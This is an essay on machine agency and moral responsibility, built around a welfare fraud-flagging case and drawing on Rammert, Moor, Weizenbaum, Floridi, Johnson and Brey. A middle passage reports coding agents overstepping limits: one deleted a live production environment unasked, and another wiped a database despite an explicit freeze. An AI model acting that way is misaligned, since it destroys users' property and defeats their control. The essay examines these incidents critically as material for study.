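# Who decides when technical systems act: moral decisions, machine agency and missing knowledge

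## From tools to systems that act

Some technical systems select among options and carry out the selection, rather than only passing on what a person does with them. Somebody's income, treatment or freedom may depend on the result. Philosophers, sociologists and lawyers disagree about who decides in such cases: the system, its designers, the organisation that owns it, or the person supervising it at the time. This is hard to settle partly because there may be nobody who knows why the system produced its result.

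A constructed example, the benefits case, shows most of the difficulty. A welfare office runs every claim through a computer model built from records of past claims. The model flags one claim as likely fraud. A caseworker opens the file and confirms the flag, and the payment stops. Who stopped it? The caseworker confirmed the flag, but she would never have opened the file without it. Officially, the model's flag could not stop the payment on its own. Developers built the model, and a manager chose how suspicious a claim has to look before a caseworker reviews it. The caseworker is the *operator*, the person who uses, supervises or confirms a system's output at the time. The claimant is the *decision-subject*, the person the decision is about.

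Britain has used a similar arrangement for years. Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, offers an advance to new claimants who cannot wait for their first payment, and in 2024/25 the government paid out 1.4 million of these advances, worth £0.8 billion. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, describes the fraud check. The model computes the probability that a request is fraudulent and passes high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or declines them. The department says that a human always decides, but it also mentions requests that it approves automatically, so humans can only be deciding the requests that some check has picked out.

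Timing further complicates the department's answer, because payment stops before any official has decided anything about the claimant. Both the BBC's *Universal Credit* and a diagram in The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) describe payment going on hold when a claim scores as risky, while the claim waits for an official's review. The delay is usually short. According to the department, the median wait for high-risk requests that an employee goes on to approve is one day longer than for automatic approvals.

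Other welfare offices are taking similar steps. American states are spending millions of dollars on untested AI systems that check food-benefit applications for errors before payment, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). In Britain the same department is testing a second model, which picks Universal Credit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes the same assurance that staff will make every decision.

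### Five levels of activity

Sociologists long assumed that machines do not make decisions. In *Technik und Handeln* ("Technology and Action"), the German sociologists Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer summarize this view as the claim that people act while machines only function, and then contest it. Werner Rammert (2008), in *Where the action is*, replaces this two-way split with a scale of five levels.

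| Level | How the device behaves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Moves only when something outside moves it | Hammer, punch card |
| Semi-active | Performs one aspect of its work by itself | Machine tool, record player |
| Re-active | Adjusts itself through feedback | Adaptive heating system |
| Pro-active | Starts its own programs | Car stabilisation, software help agent |
| Co-operative | Consists of separate units that coordinate themselves | Mobile robots, smart home |

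A brake can be at any of the five levels, depending on its equipment and how its parts connect. The simplest brake is a passive tool. Somebody pulls a lever, which presses a block against the wheel with the force of that pull. If a small motor supplies the force, the brake is semi-active. If the brake is also connected to an instrument that measures what is happening and feeds the reading back, it becomes re-active, because the braking now varies with the measurement. The brakes on high-speed trains such as the German ICE and the French TGV are pro-active. They monitor conditions inside and outside the train, compute what follows from them, and start braking without waiting for a command. If the brake units at the different wheels also exchange signals, the train has a co-operative system.

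On the first two levels, and perhaps the third, Rammert sees no gain in talking about agency. A mechanic can explain everything a hand brake does in terms of force and movement, and adding that the brake "acts" would not help anyone predict or repair it. Talking about agency becomes useful when the parts of a device can behave in more than one way, when their surroundings change what they do, and when some parts search for information to select their behaviour. Then it makes sense to ask what information the device had, what else it could have done, and who set its limits. Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer give the example of a car with an intelligent brake. The driver presses the pedal, but the on-board computer compares speed, weight and the grip of all four wheels within hundredths of a second, and turns the pressure into a new command that should prevent a skid. It is still true that the driver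 braked, but this no longer fully explains why the car slowed as it did, because control over the braking is divided between the driver and the car's chips and programs.

Rammert concedes that machines act only metaphorically if the word "action" is reserved for beings with intentions, and elsewhere in the same paper he distinguishes bare causality from contingency (the capacity to do otherwise) and from intentionality. He objects on practical grounds that this strict definition leaves researchers with no words for the difference between a hammer and a train brake. That is a good reason to describe machines with a graded vocabulary, but it isn't evidence that the brake decides anything in the way a person does.

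For the questions about responsibility, a simpler term is enough. An *active technical system* is one that starts, selects or adjusts its own operations instead of only transmitting a user's action. The re-active brake qualifies, and so does the model in the benefits case, which scores claims automatically as they arrive. The scale ranks devices by how much they do unprompted, which is a poor guide to how serious the consequences can be. A crude program that suspends payment whenever a form is overdue can leave someone unable to pay the rent, yet it would rank well below a smart home.

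### Written rules, learned models and agents

How an active system chooses between options depends on how people built it. In a rule-based program, people write the conditions in advance. A welfare office's program might flag any claim whose declared savings exceed a limit, or whose bank account already appears on another claim. Anyone who can read the program can find the line that flagged a particular claimant, and may also be able to find the official who asked for it.

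The developers of a learned model collect past examples with the right answer attached instead of writing the rule themselves. A training procedure adjusts numbers inside the model until its outputs fit those answers reasonably well, and the model then applies the same numbers to new cases. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a non-binding guide to which software falls under the EU's AI Act, gives a spam filter as an example. People label emails as spam or not spam, training extracts patterns from the labelled mail, and the filter sorts new mail by those patterns. Fraud detection works the same way with labelled transactions. In the large models of "deep learning", the adjustable numbers are the strengths of connections between layers of simple processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a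 scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, stresses that the features these layers pick out emerge in training rather than being coded by hand.

People still influence the decisions of a learned system, though it takes some effort to see how. The British advances model learned from the outcomes of earlier requests, and The Guardian's diagram shows the results of human reviews going back into the algorithm. The judgements of earlier caseworkers, including their mistakes, can therefore shape today's scores. Somebody also has to choose the probability above which a claim is flagged, and can do so without seeing the claims it affects. If the cut-off is 0.8, a claim that scores 0.79 goes through and one that scores 0.81 waits for review. If it is 0.7, both wait.

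A learned system does not necessarily keep learning after deployment. The European Commission treats change after deployment as an optional feature of AI systems, and the Department for Work and Pensions retrains its model when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities between groups. Whether a system is learned or built from written rules also does not determine which of the five levels it belongs to. Engineers could build a pro-active train brake entirely from written rules, and a learned spam filter may only move messages between folders.

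Language-model agents are the newest kind of active system, and they behave least like a tool. A language model is a learned model, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces text in response to its input. On its own it returns only words, but an agent adds software that turns some of those words into operations. A person sets a goal in ordinary language, and the model writes a next step, which may be a request to use a tool such as a web browser, a database or a payment system. The software executes the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the following step. This loop can run for many rounds before the task ends or somebody interrupts it. Suppose a welfare office told such an agent to clear a backlog of unchecked claims. The agent might look up an address, request a bank statement, draft a letter and set a payment to "suspended" without anyone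 having specified that sequence.

Before today's AI agents existed, Rammert and Schulz-Schaeffer were already describing software agents that search databases, book the cheapest trip and pay the bill, within a set task but without fixed steps. Such systems are now more general and more common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) counted more than twice as many research papers mentioning AI agents in 2025 as in the previous five years combined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and warns that their autonomy makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents often comply with harmful requests more readily than the same underlying models do as chatbots. If that is right, an agent's behaviour depends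 on its tools and surrounding software as well as its model, and therefore also on the people who put them together.

### Control and knowledge

That leaves the question of whom to blame, which moral philosophers usually answer by asking what the people involved could do and what they knew.

Under the *control condition*, a person is responsible for what happened only if they had enough control over it. Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light when a lorry hits her car from behind and pushes it into a cyclist, who is injured. Blaming her would be unfair because she could have done nothing to prevent the injury.

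The *knowledge condition* requires that a responsible person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might follow. If a man serves almond cake to a guest who has never mentioned an allergy and the guest falls ill, most people would excuse him, because he had full control over the cake but no way of knowing about the allergy. They would not excuse him if the guest had warned him the week before and he had forgotten.

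According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of moral responsibility include both conditions and also require that the person acted freely. The entry calls this last requirement probably the most important and also one of the most contested. In an office, a quota of files per hour is more likely to limit a caseworker's freedom than a threat, which is rare. Because a quota does this by reducing the caseworker's control over each file, the control condition can cover most such cases.

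The caseworker in the benefits case has control if she can reject the flag and if her rejection releases the money. Whether she knows enough is less certain. In the British arrangement, she sees no risk score and does not learn that the model made the referral. The Department for Work and Pensions withholds this information deliberately and mixes high-risk requests with others from a control group, to guard against human bias. The advantage is that a caseworker who cannot tell the two apart has to look at the evidence in each file. But the system is also opaque to her, because she does not know the steps by which it reached its output. She may not need to know them to judge whether a request is genuine, but she would need them to explain to a claimant why his request was selected.

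Critics of the newer British trial argue that claimants learn too little about why the department selected them. The department replies that some criteria must stay confidential to protect the benefit system. IBTimes UK, citing a research group called the Administrative Fairness Lab, reports that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error, so an official who treated selection as proof of error would be wrong about four times in five. She could hardly plead ignorance if she had seen that figure, though she would have a better excuse if her managers had kept it from her.

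The developers know far more about the model but have no control over the individual file. When everyone involved lacks sufficient knowledge or control, people may look for somebody to hold responsible and find nobody who qualifies. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Cause, decider and answerer

"Who stopped the payment?" can mean what caused the outcome, who decided it, or who must answer for it. People often switch between these meanings without noticing, even though the answers may differ.

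An outcome can have many causes. The payment would have gone out if there had been no flag, if the caseworker had not given confirmation, or perhaps if there had been no cut-off. Some causes are not people, and a person can be a cause without having decided anything, as the driver at the red light shows.

*Decision attribution*, saying who or what made a given decision, is narrower than saying what caused the outcome. It identifies whoever or whatever settled on that outcome when another was available. In a letter to members of parliament, the British department distinguishes the two, perhaps unintentionally. As quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, the department said the advances model "directly saved" less than £5 million over three years by identifying around 7,000 high-risk requests, which a member of staff then rejected. This treats the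 model as a cause of the savings and the staff as the ones who decided to refuse the requests, and both can be true. But a department that counts its model among the causes of justified refusals must also count it among the causes of mistaken ones.

Who must answer for an outcome depends largely on roles, and a role can make someone answerable for an outcome they neither caused nor decided. Parents pay for the window their child broke. The Department for Work and Pensions names the head of one of its units as the "senior responsible owner" of the advances model, and that official does not need to have seen any of the requests. Answering can mean explaining, apologising, repairing the damage or accepting a penalty, and different people may owe each of these.

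A dispute in New Zealand shows that these questions can have different answers in practice. A recent law required some people on benefits to confirm their circumstances at least once every 52 weeks. Officials could not keep up with the paperwork, and some people who had sent in their confirmation still lost their payments. The prime minister had told Parliament that this had not happened. The social development minister first answered "No" when asked in Parliament whether the reviews had wrongly cut any main benefits. Under further questioning she said, "They were delays. They're not policy changes." Asked whether the delays had cut anyone's benefits, she replied, "Possibly." An opposition politician blamed automated decision-making. Parliament had decided on the yearly check, but nobody said they had decided that these particular people should lose their payments. The ministry apologised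 and paid them back. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that the ministry could not say how many people had lost payments or for how long, because the information was held in individual client files.

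## What makes a machine's output a decision

Payments can stop without anyone deciding that they should, as happened to some New Zealanders while officials fell behind with paperwork. So before asking who decided in the benefits case, it helps to ask whether the model's flag was itself a decision or only an event that led to one. The answer depends on how broadly "decision" is defined.

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), the American philosopher James Moor distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of making a decision. In the narrow sense, it is just arriving at a selection, as when someone picks a card during a card trick. In the broad sense, it also includes investigating and weighing possible courses of action beforehand. He thought that some computers already made decisions in the broad sense, and was answering people who thought computers could decide only in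 the narrow sense, as a tossed coin can.

### Selection

The least demanding test is whether the system could have done something else. Rammert calls this *contingency*, the middle of three levels of agency that apply to both people and machines. The first level, *causality*, only requires having an effect, so a cash machine and a bank clerk who hand over money are equivalent. The third, *intentionality*, covers meaningful, reflective action. Many people reserve it for conscious beings by definition, though Rammert points out that software agents can also use a vocabulary of beliefs and intentions to coordinate their work. Each level has degrees, and contingency ranges from choosing among preset options to generating new courses of action.

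The flag in the benefits case belongs at the bottom of that range. Developers gave the software two options, to flag a claim or let it through. The learned model only estimates a probability for each claim, such as 0.81, and the surrounding software selects an option by comparing that score with the cut-off the manager chose. A language-model agent working through the same backlog would rank higher, since it could put together a series of steps that nobody had listed.

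The caseworker also has options, since she can confirm or reject a flag, but she may not be using them. Rammert thinks people spend most of their time on routine, and he estimates that only five per cent of their activities involve reflected intentions. If she confirms every flag within seconds, out of habit, she may be adding very little to the software's selection.

Many things that nobody would call deciders also pass this test, such as a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is cold and leaves it off when the room is warm. One way to exclude the thermostat is to require a mind. The philosopher Babushkina, in *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, describes a decision as a state of mind, a choice between actions that is distinct from carrying one out. Someone can decide to do something and then be unable to do it, or change her mind when new evidence arrives. An Australian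 court has similarly ruled that a decision needs a mental process. On this view, the caseworker decides when she settles on confirming the flag, even if her computer crashes before she can click. The model's flag may also wait in a queue before it has any effect, but the model does not reconsider it during that time.

Moor rejects part of this requirement. People often choose food or clothes without knowing why they chose them, and drivers in heavy traffic make complicated decisions while thinking about something else. Since people can decide without being conscious of it, he concludes that consciousness isn't essential to deciding. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that something without any mind can decide. The distracted driver still has a mind, and can turn her attention to the road if a child runs out.

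Moor's better argument rests on Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program could not calculate every possible game, which by Samuel's estimate would have taken 10²¹ centuries. Instead, it looked a few moves ahead and scored each position it could reach with a sum of the form w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, where each f measures a feature of the board and each w is that feature's weight. Over many games, some of them against itself, the program adjusted the weights and tried out different features. It began as a poor player and, Moor reports, eventually beat a human champion. He calls this a paradigm of decision making because the program identifies the available moves, evaluates them and selects one based on that evaluation.

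By that standard, the fraud model does less than Samuel's checkers program did decades earlier. Samuel's program compared moves by what would follow from them. The fraud model evaluates the claim but does not compare what would happen if the office kept paying or stopped. If anyone in the benefits case makes that comparison, it is the caseworker or the manager who set the cut-off.

### Reasons

The claimant will probably care less about what the software compared than about why his money stopped. In *Gründe geben* ("Giving Reasons"), the German philosopher Andreas Kaminski (2019) argues that the concept of a decision includes a reference to reasons, so anyone who treats something as a decision has already allowed others to ask for the reasons behind it. He does not claim that people always give reasons, that giving them is easy, or that everyone will accept them. A caseworker who gives no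 reason when the claimant asks why she confirmed the flag has still made a decision.

A reason can be good or bad, whereas a cause can only be necessary or sufficient. If the office tells the claimant that his payment stopped because his score was 0.81 and the cut-off was 0.8, it has described a cause, and he can do little except check the arithmetic. If it tells him instead that he claimed to live alone while another claimant gave the same address, he can reply that this is a bad reason, because the other man moved out in March.

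The office can usually find a reason of this kind when the program is rule-based, and whoever wanted the rule about shared addresses can defend it or admit it was a mistake. If a learned model scored the claim, there may be nobody who can explain why it got that score. The office could still say that the model is usually right, but Kaminski thinks this is sometimes the wrong kind of reason.

Kaminski describes systems as making decisions even when the reasons for their outputs are inaccessible, and says that the missing reasons violate a norm that applies to decisions. One could instead conclude that such outputs are not decisions, but Kaminski's choice seems better, at least for claimants. Otherwise, an office could avoid having to give reasons by buying software that nobody understands.

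But this test does not settle who decides. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold and the people in it want to be warm. That reason belongs to the people, and nobody would ask the thermostat to defend it. Similarly, the reason behind a written rule belongs to the official who wanted the rule. Looking for reasons therefore tends to lead to people rather than to the machine, provided that there are people who had those reasons.

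### Judgment

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who created the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966, was worried that its users believed the computer was intelligent. He was willing to say that computers decide, but his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) distinguishes deciding from choosing. According to Just Tech's short summary of the book, deciding is a computational activity that people can ultimately program, while choosing is the product of judgment, which can take in non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

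A conclusion that a computer reaches by logic alone is therefore not a judgment. Weizenbaum calls it "a logical process which could have only one outcome", in a passage from the book that *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes. This is compatible with Rammert's contingency, although it sounds like a denial that the computer could have done otherwise. The fraud model will give the same score if it receives the same claim twice, but a different claim might have gone through. Making the outcome less predictable would not make it a judgment. Developers usually run language models with some randomness, so the same request can lead to different answers, but Weizenbaum had already compared computers making judicial decisions to very sophisticated coin-flipping.

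He accepted that computers might sometimes reach "correct" decisions in a court or a psychiatric clinic, but his deeper objection was that they would always do so on bases no human being should accept. He argued that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, people should not give them tasks that demand wisdom. Berry concludes from this that the limits of computation are ethical, and that people should ask which problems suit a computer as well as which ones it can solve.

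In the benefits case, the software produces the flag by calculation, so in Weizenbaum's terms it has decided without choosing. The caseworker can choose, because she might notice that the claimant's wife died in the month when his dates stopped making sense, and conclude that he was confused rather than dishonest. But if her managers only let her tick boxes on a checklist, she is calculating too. A person's job can therefore involve both deciding and choosing, and an office can change the balance without installing any software.

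Some developers now say they are aiming for judgment. An essay from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, quotes the constitution for Claude, Anthropic's language model, as favouring "cultivating good values and judgment over strict rules and decision procedures". This describes the company's aim and can't show that the company has achieved it. Weizenbaum could correctly reply that the model's operations are still calculations, but a critic would then have to explain why calculation could never produce judgment. The distinction between the two words does not explain this.

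### Competence

Moor thought that observation should settle much of this dispute, because how good a computer is at an intellectual activity is mainly an empirical matter. For most activities, he argued, nobody yet knew whether computers would match people. He criticised both the researchers who promised that computers soon would and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that all intelligent behaviour involves capacities that nobody can program, because he thought neither side had enough evidence.

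What counts as evidence depends on the kind of decision. When the standard is clear, as in betting on horses, results can be enough. If a bettor keeps picking winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, so anyone assessing her grading has to look at how she justifies it. Moor's example of a computer that could offer justifications was MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on drugs for bacterial infections. It contained more than 200 rules, each with conditions and a conclusion, and a doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information or how it had arrived at its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

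This gave Moor an answer to Weizenbaum, who regarded computers as outsiders to human affairs. Moor replied that an outsider may lack information, but an informed outsider can be competent, and a computer that will never have an infection may still be good at treating infections. He also noted that Weizenbaum had not said whether the "bases" he found unacceptable for computer decisions were the computer's internal operations or the justifications it could offer. Weizenbaum had not shown that people must always reject either.

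A fraud flag involves both kinds of standard. An investigation makes it fairly clear whether a claim contained an error, so an office can record how often its flags were right. Whether to stop a person's money during the investigation is fuzzier, and a good record of detecting errors does little to settle it. In Moor's example, a company announces that a computer has decided on layoffs for 20 per cent of the staff, when the computer has only worked out who has the least seniority. A welfare office makes the same mistake if it cites its model's accuracy to defend the policy of stopping payments.

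Observation also has limits that Moor did not discuss at length. *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise* argues that nobody could ever build a computer that reliably decides whether to launch nuclear missiles on warning of an attack. Whether or not "ever" is too strong, there is no realistic way to test such a system, because the test would need a nuclear attack. A welfare office has no such excuse for skipping tests, since it can try its model on old claims before using it on new ones.

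Competence is a test of whether to entrust a decision to a system, but it doesn't show whether the system makes decisions at all, because incompetent people make them too.

### The category-error argument

On a more sceptical view, it is a mistake to say that the system decided anything. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of "autonomous". Engineers call a system autonomous if it carries out operations without a prompt at every step. Philosophers who follow Kant use the word for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. Anyone who treats a system that is autonomous in the engineers' sense as autonomous in Kant's sense makes what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a category mistake. They attribute a property to something that could not possibly have it, like someone who asks whether one number is heavier than another. Medsker and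 Virmani argue that what looks like a system deciding is always the product of objectives, constraints and options that human beings chose.

Medsker and Virmani are concerned that "The system stopped your payment" sounds like a full explanation but leaves out the people who chose the training data, set the cut-off and made a flag stop the claimant's payment. They want incident reports to name the human decisions that gave a system its permissions, which is good advice whether or not machines can make decisions.

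Moor worried, conversely, that people who refuse to call computers decision makers will underestimate how much control they are handing over. He argued that the objection that humans merely use computers to make decisions confuses the *power* to decide with the *ability* to decide. Many people may be able to make presidential decisions, but only the president has the power to, through an election under the Constitution. Americans use their president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Similarly, people can give a computer the power to decide without making each decision themselves.

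The dispute is easiest to judge when no human chose or foresaw the particular output, and Medsker and Virmani describe two such cases. In the first, Amazon asked its coding agent Kiro to fix a defect in a tool that shows customers their cloud costs. The agent deleted the whole production environment (the live version that customers use) without asking anyone, intending to rebuild it, and caused a 13-hour outage in mainland China. In the second, the user Jason Lemkin had told an agent on the coding platform Replit not to touch his live data and had declared a freeze on changes. The agent still wiped a database with records of more than 1,200 executives.

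Part of the category-error argument still holds in these cases. People chose the permissions that made the deletions possible, and they could have chosen narrower ones. But nobody chose the deletions, and Lemkin had expressly forbidden the one in his case. If a manager lends a new employee the key to the archive and tells him to throw nothing away, and he empties a shelf into the bin, the manager may have been careless, but it would be odd to say that she decided to destroy the files. The comparison shows that choosing what a system can do is different from choosing what it does. It doesn't show that a coding agent is like an employee, since a dog that got into the archive might do similar damage.

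According to *From Asimov's laws to real world challenges*, computers already make decisions that their designers cannot predict. Unpredictability alone would not make Kiro's deletion a decision, because dice are unpredictable too. Unlike a throw of the dice, however, the deletion was related to Kiro's task, since a freshly built environment might well have been free of the defect. It is hard to describe the deletion as anything other than a terrible way of reaching a goal. Medsker and Virmani themselves write that the agent "determined" that deletion was the most efficient path, and refer to the agent's "judgment".

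The category-error argument succeeds against the claim that these systems are autonomous in Kant's sense, but it doesn't rule out saying that a system decided. "Decide" has weaker senses that do not require moral autonomy, and Samuel's program already satisfied one of them. The argument also recommends tracing outcomes to human choices, which doesn't guarantee that the right human gets the attention. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error" because an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that this explanation blames the engineer and ignores the agent's design. They add that Amazon had a rule requiring two people to approve such changes, but had written it for human engineers and never extended it to the agent. Moor (1985) called this kind of omission a policy vacuum.

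A *techno-decision* is a decision whose outcome a technical system wholly or largely determines, whoever the decider turns out to be, so the term takes no side in the dispute. The deletions were techno-decisions, and so is putting a payment on hold until an official can look at the claim, as the British system does. The stopped payment in the benefits case is harder to classify, because it depends on what the caseworker does with the flag. The software largely determines the outcome if she confirms nearly every flag she sees, but not if she investigates each file and often rejects the flag.

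### Moral decisions

Most techno-decisions have no moral importance. A spam filter, for example, selects between options when it moves an advertisement to another folder. Babushkina observes that decision-making stops being normatively neutral when it concerns actions that may affect the well-being of oneself or others. The benefits case meets this condition because the claimant may need the money for rent. Other people also have an interest in the outcome, including the taxpayers who fund the benefit and the claimants further down the queue.

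A decision is also moral because it trades values against each other, and these values can be hard to see. Suppose the manager lowers the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7, and 400 claims have scores between the two. If the scores are accurate, roughly 300 of these claims are fraudulent and 100 are honest. The new cut-off catches the 300 but makes 100 honest people wait for money they are entitled to. By choosing it, the manager has accepted one honest person's delay for every three frauds caught, even if she thought of it as a technical setting.

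Moor held that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or which of them come first. He accepted many other kinds of computer decision and could even imagine cases in which people should not be able to override them, for instance if computers drove much more safely than people and accidents rose sharply whenever somebody took the wheel. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that this separation is impossible, because values are intertwined with the way computers make decisions. The cut-off supports her, because it builds a priority between catching fraud and paying people on time into every flag, whether or not anybody thought about it. This holds even though no welfare office would ask its software to revise the ultimate norms Moor had in mind, such as human life and happiness.

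This is why an output can settle a moral matter even when nothing in the system represents it as moral. The philosopher Martin Peterson says in Texas A&M University's *The ethics of AI* (2025) that AI can mimic human decision-making but cannot truly make moral choices. Even if he is right, the stopped payment is no less serious for the claimant. A driver who never thinks about pedestrians can still run one over, and the harm to the pedestrian makes that a moral matter. The fraud model may have inputs for addresses, bank accounts and dates but none for when the rent is due. In that case, it will give a man with savings the same score as a man about to lose his flat if their forms look alike.

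## Whether a machine can make a moral decision

A fraud model's output can settle a moral matter, but that doesn't mean the model made a moral decision. Many philosophers think only people can make moral decisions, and they usually treat this as a question about moral agency. The handbook chapter *Artificial moral agents* uses this term for robots and programs that can make moral decisions and act on them.

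*From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) draws the standard view of a moral agent from existing definitions. A moral agent can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. Other people expect it to keep to moral standards, and it is responsible for what it does. Someone who finds a wallet, judges that she ought to hand it in, and therefore takes it to the police meets this description. Young children and animals do not, and machines seem even worse candidates. Anyone who thinks a machine can be a moral agent has to drop one of these requirements or show that a machine can meet them all.

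### Moral agency without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, define an agent as anything that is interactive, autonomous and adaptable. A system is interactive if it changes state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can also change state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. They call an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil, and do not require it to have free will or mental states, or to be responsible for what it does.

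Floridi gives the example of two hospital carers, H and W, whom an observer watches through a camera. Both record how patients are doing, act on their own initiative, and change their methods when a treatment fails. H kills a patient and W cures one. One carer is a human and the other is a program. Floridi argues that the observer should count both as moral agents if she can't tell which is which.

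The argument depends on what the observer can see. Floridi and Sanders call this the *level of abstraction*, the set of features someone uses to describe a system. Changing the level can change the verdict, as their example of Menace shows. Menace is a noughts-and-crosses player that the computer scientist Donald Michie made out of matchboxes, with one box for each of about 300 positions. Each box holds coloured beads that stand for possible moves, and a bead drawn at random determines the next one. After a defeat, Michie removed the beads for the moves that had led to it. After a draw or a win, he added more beads of the colours drawn, and eventually Menace stopped losing.

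Someone who watches a single game sees Menace respond and choose but can't see it learn, so at this level it is not adaptable and therefore not an agent. Someone who watches a whole tournament sees its way of playing change, so at that level it is an agent. But someone who can also look inside the boxes sees it follow the same fixed procedure throughout, drawing a bead and then updating the count, so at this level it is again neither adaptable nor an agent.

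People could also disagree about whether the fraud model in the benefits case is an agent. A welfare adviser who has seen only its flags, over several years of retraining, would notice the pattern changing and might call the model an agent, but a developer who can read the training procedure would not call it one. It seems odd that the adviser's ignorance should help to make the model a moral agent.

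Floridi answers that the choice of level isn't arbitrary, because people can compare levels by how well they serve a purpose, and most users of modern software have no access to the code. Insisting on the most detailed level could also rule out human agency. If neuroscientists could one day describe everything in a caseworker's brain, her learning might look like a fixed procedure too, but few people would conclude that she had never been an agent.

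The dependence on levels may be tolerable, but the account of morality is more doubtful. For Floridi and Sanders, an agent is morally good if all its actions respect a certain threshold, and evil if any action violates it. For a spam filter, the threshold could be the percentage of emails that end up in the wrong folder. For the fraud model, it could be the share of honest claimants whose money arrives late. But Floridi accepts that people use ethical judgment to set the acceptable value. If a manager decides that paying two honest claimants in a hundred late is acceptable, the manager has made the moral decision, whether or not the model stays within that limit.

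### Purposes that come from people

In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents*, Deborah Johnson (2006) starts from a traditional account of action, in which an agent's mental states (beliefs, desires and an intention to act) cause the agent to do something that affects someone who can be helped or harmed. Johnson grants that a computer's internal states can cause behaviour that harms people. But she argues that a computer has no intention to act, because such intentions arise from an agent's freedom.

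Johnson also denies that computers are neutral objects like rocks. People make computers for a purpose, and the designers' intentions shape how the machine responds to each input. Users then supply the input with intentions of their own. When a welfare office's model flags a claim, the result depends on the developers' aims, the way the model is built to pick out suspicious claims, and the office's aims in running it. Johnson therefore calls computers moral entities and thinks nobody should examine their behaviour separately from the people behind it.

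Johnson's argument works well for a rule-based program, in which each condition expresses what somebody wanted. It fits less well with cases like Amazon's coding agent, which got its general purpose from people but deleted a live system that nobody wanted deleted. The origin of a purpose also can't settle the question alone, since a caseworker may have learned her honesty from her parents, but it is still hers. On Johnson's account, the caseworker differs from the computer because she is free, but philosophers disagree about what freedom requires even in people.

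Floridi avoids that dispute by setting a much weaker requirement. He considers an agent free enough if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently. A learning program may meet this requirement if "chosen" means only "selected", but Johnson would reject that definition.

### Speed bumps

The French sociologist Bruno Latour thought that philosophers looked for morality in too few places. His example, as Brey retells it, is a rule that cars should drive slowly through a crowded neighbourhood. A police officer can enforce the rule by waving cars down, a sign can display it, and a speed bump can force drivers to obey it. Latour calls anything that carries such a "program of action" an agent, whether human or not. He also holds that people never act alone. When a driver fastens her seat belt, the warning light, the engineers who designed it and the police who check all contribute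 to her good behaviour.

The Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek accepts much of this but rejects Latour's symmetry between people and things. He thinks artefacts help to shape moral decisions but don't make them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his description of them as "active mediators" of how people perceive and act. One of his best-known examples is the ultrasound scan in pregnancy. By showing that a fetus may have a serious condition, the scan presents it as a possible patient and gives the parents a choice that earlier generations never faced, though the parents still make that choice themselves.

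A fraud flag affects the caseworker in a similar way. It marks a file as possible fraud, and she now has to confirm or reject a suspicion she might never have had. Verbeek's account describes this well, but it is less useful when a system puts the payment on hold before anyone looks at the file. The system then has no human decision to shape, because the only ones involved were made earlier, about how to build and use it.

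Brey thinks that calling artefacts moral agents has advantages, because it draws attention to things that ethics used to ignore, but it also hides a difference between artefacts and people. An ambulance driver can persuade a police officer to let her through, but she can't reason with a speed bump. People can only rebuild or remove it. Brey also criticises an earlier paper in which Johnson and Powers called artefacts agents with intentional states. They argued that a speed bump, unlike a pothole, slows cars because someone designed it to. Brey agrees about the design but says the relevant intentions belong to the designers and traffic controllers, not to the speed bump.

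He proposes the term *moral factor* for anything that helps determine a moral outcome or someone's moral behaviour. A factor is positive if it supports a given moral principle and negative if it undermines that principle. It can also be intentional or accidental. If the principle is safe driving, the speed bump is an intentional positive factor, and a pothole that happens to slow traffic is an accidental positive one. Oil that someone pours on the road to cause crashes is an intentional negative factor.

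The same fraud model can be an intentional positive factor relative to protecting public money and an accidental negative one relative to paying honest people on time. But "accidental" is too kind a word, because a manager who lowers the cut-off may know that about a hundred more honest claimants will have to wait, even if she doesn't want them to. Brey's vocabulary distinguishes intended effects from unintended ones but has no separate category for effects that people foresee and accept. This gap is easy to fill, and his proposal otherwise keeps most of what Latour noticed without suggesting that a speed bump makes decisions.

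### Whether agency without responsibility hides the people

The theologians Fritz and Brandt (2019) conclude that calling technology an agent, or a moral agent, is unconvincing both descriptively and ethically. They argue that people who do so accept that it may become impossible to establish properly who is responsible when many people and machines are involved. They would reserve the term for human beings. In *Moral agency without responsibility?*, Fritz, Brandt and colleagues examine the models of Floridi, Johnson and Verbeek with this problem in mind.

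If welfare officials describe a model as the moral agent that stopped a payment, each of them may sound like a bystander to the claimant.

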